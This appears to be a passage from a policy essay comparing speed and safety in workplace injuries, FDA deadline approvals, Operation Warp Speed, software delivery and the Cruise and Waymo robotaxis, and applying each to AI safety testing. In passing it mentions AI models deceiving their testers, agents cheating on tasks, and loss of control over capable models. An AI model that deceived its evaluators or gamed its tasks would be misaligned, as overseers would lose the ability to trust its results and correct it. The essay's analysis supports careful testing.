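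The link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and where companies depended on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. These conditions make injuries more expensive or harder to ignore. Scrutiny may also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that managers discuss safety more often on calls when more analysts attend. Analysts can evidently monitor companies as well as set targets for them.

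AI companies that sell shares to the public will face forecasts of this kind. The studies suggest watching the quarters in which a company only just meets its target. Corner-cutting would be harder to detect at an AI company than at a factory, though, because injuries show up in a factory's log within the year, while a skipped test for deception may leave no trace until much later.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

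Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide on most applications by a deadline, now about ten months for standard reviews and six for urgent ones. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to later be withdrawn from the market or receive a new boxed warning, the FDA's strongest.

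The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch", according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He published corrected figures that July. The FDA published its own list of 314 drugs, 88 of them approved close to a deadline.

| Share of drugs with later safety problems | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
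|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and co-authors, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Carpenter's corrected figures, July 2008 | 15% | 5% |
| FDA, withdrawals only | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| FDA, new boxed warnings only | 11.4% | 8.4% |
| FDA, either problem, counting each drug once | 14.8% | 10.2% |

The last row combines the FDA's two lists. Carpenter and the FDA both find problems with about 15% of the near-deadline drugs, but they disagree about how often the other drugs had problems. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap if that rate is 5%, as Carpenter finds, but could easily explain it if the rate is the FDA's 10%. The numbers are small enough for single cases to matter, and two of the FDA's ten near-deadline warnings are for two forms of the same antibiotic, Trovan.

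Later work hasn't settled the matter. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions pile up before deadlines, and again linked those approvals to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, all FDA staff, published a critical comment, *Time Enough for Safety*. In 2017, FDA officials examined more than 200 drugs and found that approval close to the deadline did not predict withdrawals or boxed warnings (Mezher, 2017, *Priority Review Drugs Have Higher Likelihood of Getting Boxed Warning After Approval*). But only 11 of those drugs were withdrawn and 30 received new warnings, so the officials could have missed a moderate effect.

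*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) included more events because it also counted the FDA's public safety notices. It followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and recorded 123 safety events. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). On balance, the evidence favours a real effect, though its size is very uncertain.

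Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had safety problems at less than half the rate of other drugs. Shorter reviews are unlikely to make drugs safer, so the FDA probably finishes quickly when a drug raises few doubts. The length of a test is therefore a poor guide to its quality unless the cases are equally difficult. This slightly supports OpenAI's defence of its shorter tests, but its newer models were harder to test than its older ones.

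Pressure to finish can also arise without a rival or an official deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the US, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. December accounts for 18.6% of approvals in their data, although they know of no country that judges its regulators on year-end totals. In the US and Europe, where they could check, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects. American regulators also hurried before Thanksgiving, and Asian regulators before Lunar New Year.

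The December drugs were no more novel than the rest, and companies didn't seem to time their applications to exploit the rush. Cohen and co-authors think regulators want to finish pending work before the year ends. If so, a government agency that took over AI testing would remove competitive pressure but could still rush at the end of the year. As one remedy, they propose a "holding tank", in which approvals from busy periods are reviewed again before they take effect. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research could serve a similar purpose.

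The paper does not conclude that faster approval is bad overall. If regulators are usually too cautious, patients may gain more from earlier treatment than they lose from side effects.

Drug regulators have a large advantage over people who test AI because drugs stay the same for years. In Downing and colleagues' data, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. An AI company replaces its best model several times in that period, so if a fault took that long to appear, the company would already be relying on newer, much more capable models that might share it.

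### Buying speed without dropping the tests

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is a well-known attempt to pay for speed. It began in May 2020 and had a budget of about \$18 billion by that autumn. Normally a company finishes one stage of trials before it pays for the next, and builds large factories only when it knows the product works. Under Warp Speed, the stages overlapped, and companies made millions of doses while the final trials were running. The government bore most of the risk that these doses would be useless.

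Suppose a trial and preparing a factory each take six months, the factory costs \$1 billion, and the vaccine has a 50% chance of working. Doing both at once saves six months and wastes \$500 million on average, or about \$83 million for each month saved. The trial is just as long and strict. This might be a reckless gamble for a company that had to survive on its own sales, but it was a bargain for a government facing thousands of deaths a week.

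Money also shortened part of the trial. Researchers had to wait until enough volunteers caught Covid-19 to compare the vaccine with a placebo, and doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves that wait. Pfizer, which paid for its own development but had an advance order from the government, enrolled about 43,000 people. It counted 170 cases, eight of them in the vaccinated group.

More money could not shorten the follow-up. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers observed for two months after the second dose. Pfizer's large trial began on 27 July and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, so this fixed wait of nearly three months took up more than half of the time between those dates. In the earlier formula, $T = S + W/n$, Warp Speed made $W/n$ very small but did not change $S$.

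Even a trial of that size can't detect very rare harms. In April 2021, US officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after six cases of a rare, dangerous blood clot among nearly seven million doses. They could pause it because doctors reported the cases, the vaccine didn't spread by itself, and people who had not yet received it could wait.

AI companies could copy Warp Speed's method by building monitoring systems and training outside testers before a model exists, at the risk of wasting the money if the model turns out differently. But Warp Speed relied on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and vaccine technology, and its trials had an agreed measure of success. Researchers don't yet agree on what a trial of methods for controlling very capable AI would measure.

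### Software that changes every day

DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, has found for years that the fastest teams also tend to be among the most reliable. When software companies released new versions only every few months, many managers assumed that more frequent releases would break more things. In DORA's 2024 survey, teams in the top group released changes several times a day, and about 5% of their changes caused a failure that needed fixing. In the slowest group, about 40% did.

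The pattern was imperfect, since the second-fastest group had more failures than the third. Better engineers may also explain why some teams are both fast and reliable. But a plausible mechanism linking speed to reliability is that small changes are easier to test, and when one fails, engineers know where to look and can reverse it within minutes.

AI has complicated this result. In DORA's 2024 survey, teams that used more AI delivered software slightly more slowly and with noticeably less stability. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, teams that used more AI delivered faster, but still with less stability. Tools that help people write code faster don't by themselves improve the tests the code has to pass.

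Suppose a firm uses AI to double the number of code changes its developers make, from 100 a week to 200, and 3 in every 100 are still later reversed. By this measure, the firm would gain speed without making each change less reliable, but the number of bad changes would also double, from 3 a week to 6.

For ordinary software, having more failures because the firm makes more changes is usually tolerable, since each failure is small and the firm can undo it. This would be a poor rule for developing dangerous AI, where taking twice as many risky steps in a month would roughly double that month's risk. Counts of reversed changes also miss faults that nobody noticed. AI companies can withdraw a faulty model from customers just as quickly as software firms can reverse a change, but they can't recall stolen weights or undo an attack that a model has already carried out.

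### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis use AI and can physically harm people, and two companies have operated them in San Francisco. Cruise, owned by General Motors, began charging for driverless rides there in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo, a sister company of Google.

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than \$10 billion on it.

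Waymo kept expanding. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

The contrast between Waymo and Cruise supports the view that safety and speed go together, since Cruise reached paying customers in San Francisco first and then lost its whole business. But Waymo also had more time, having begun as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise existed. And Cruise's concealment did as much damage as the crash, so a company that had the same accident and reported it fully might have recovered.

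Robotaxi companies can also learn from failures that hurt nobody. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. No child was injured, and Waymo recalled and updated its software that December. The cars had broken a clear rule in public, cameras on the buses had recorded it, and the fault had recurred often enough for people to recognise it.

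Rarer harms take much longer to measure, even in driving. American drivers cause roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles of average driving. That distance was enough for Waymo to show that its cars cause fewer injuries, but it would need several hundred million miles to show with any confidence that they kill fewer people. An AI company can count how often its agents cheat on tasks, as Waymo counts minor crashes, but it can't keep collecting cases of lost control over a very capable model until it has a reliable rate.
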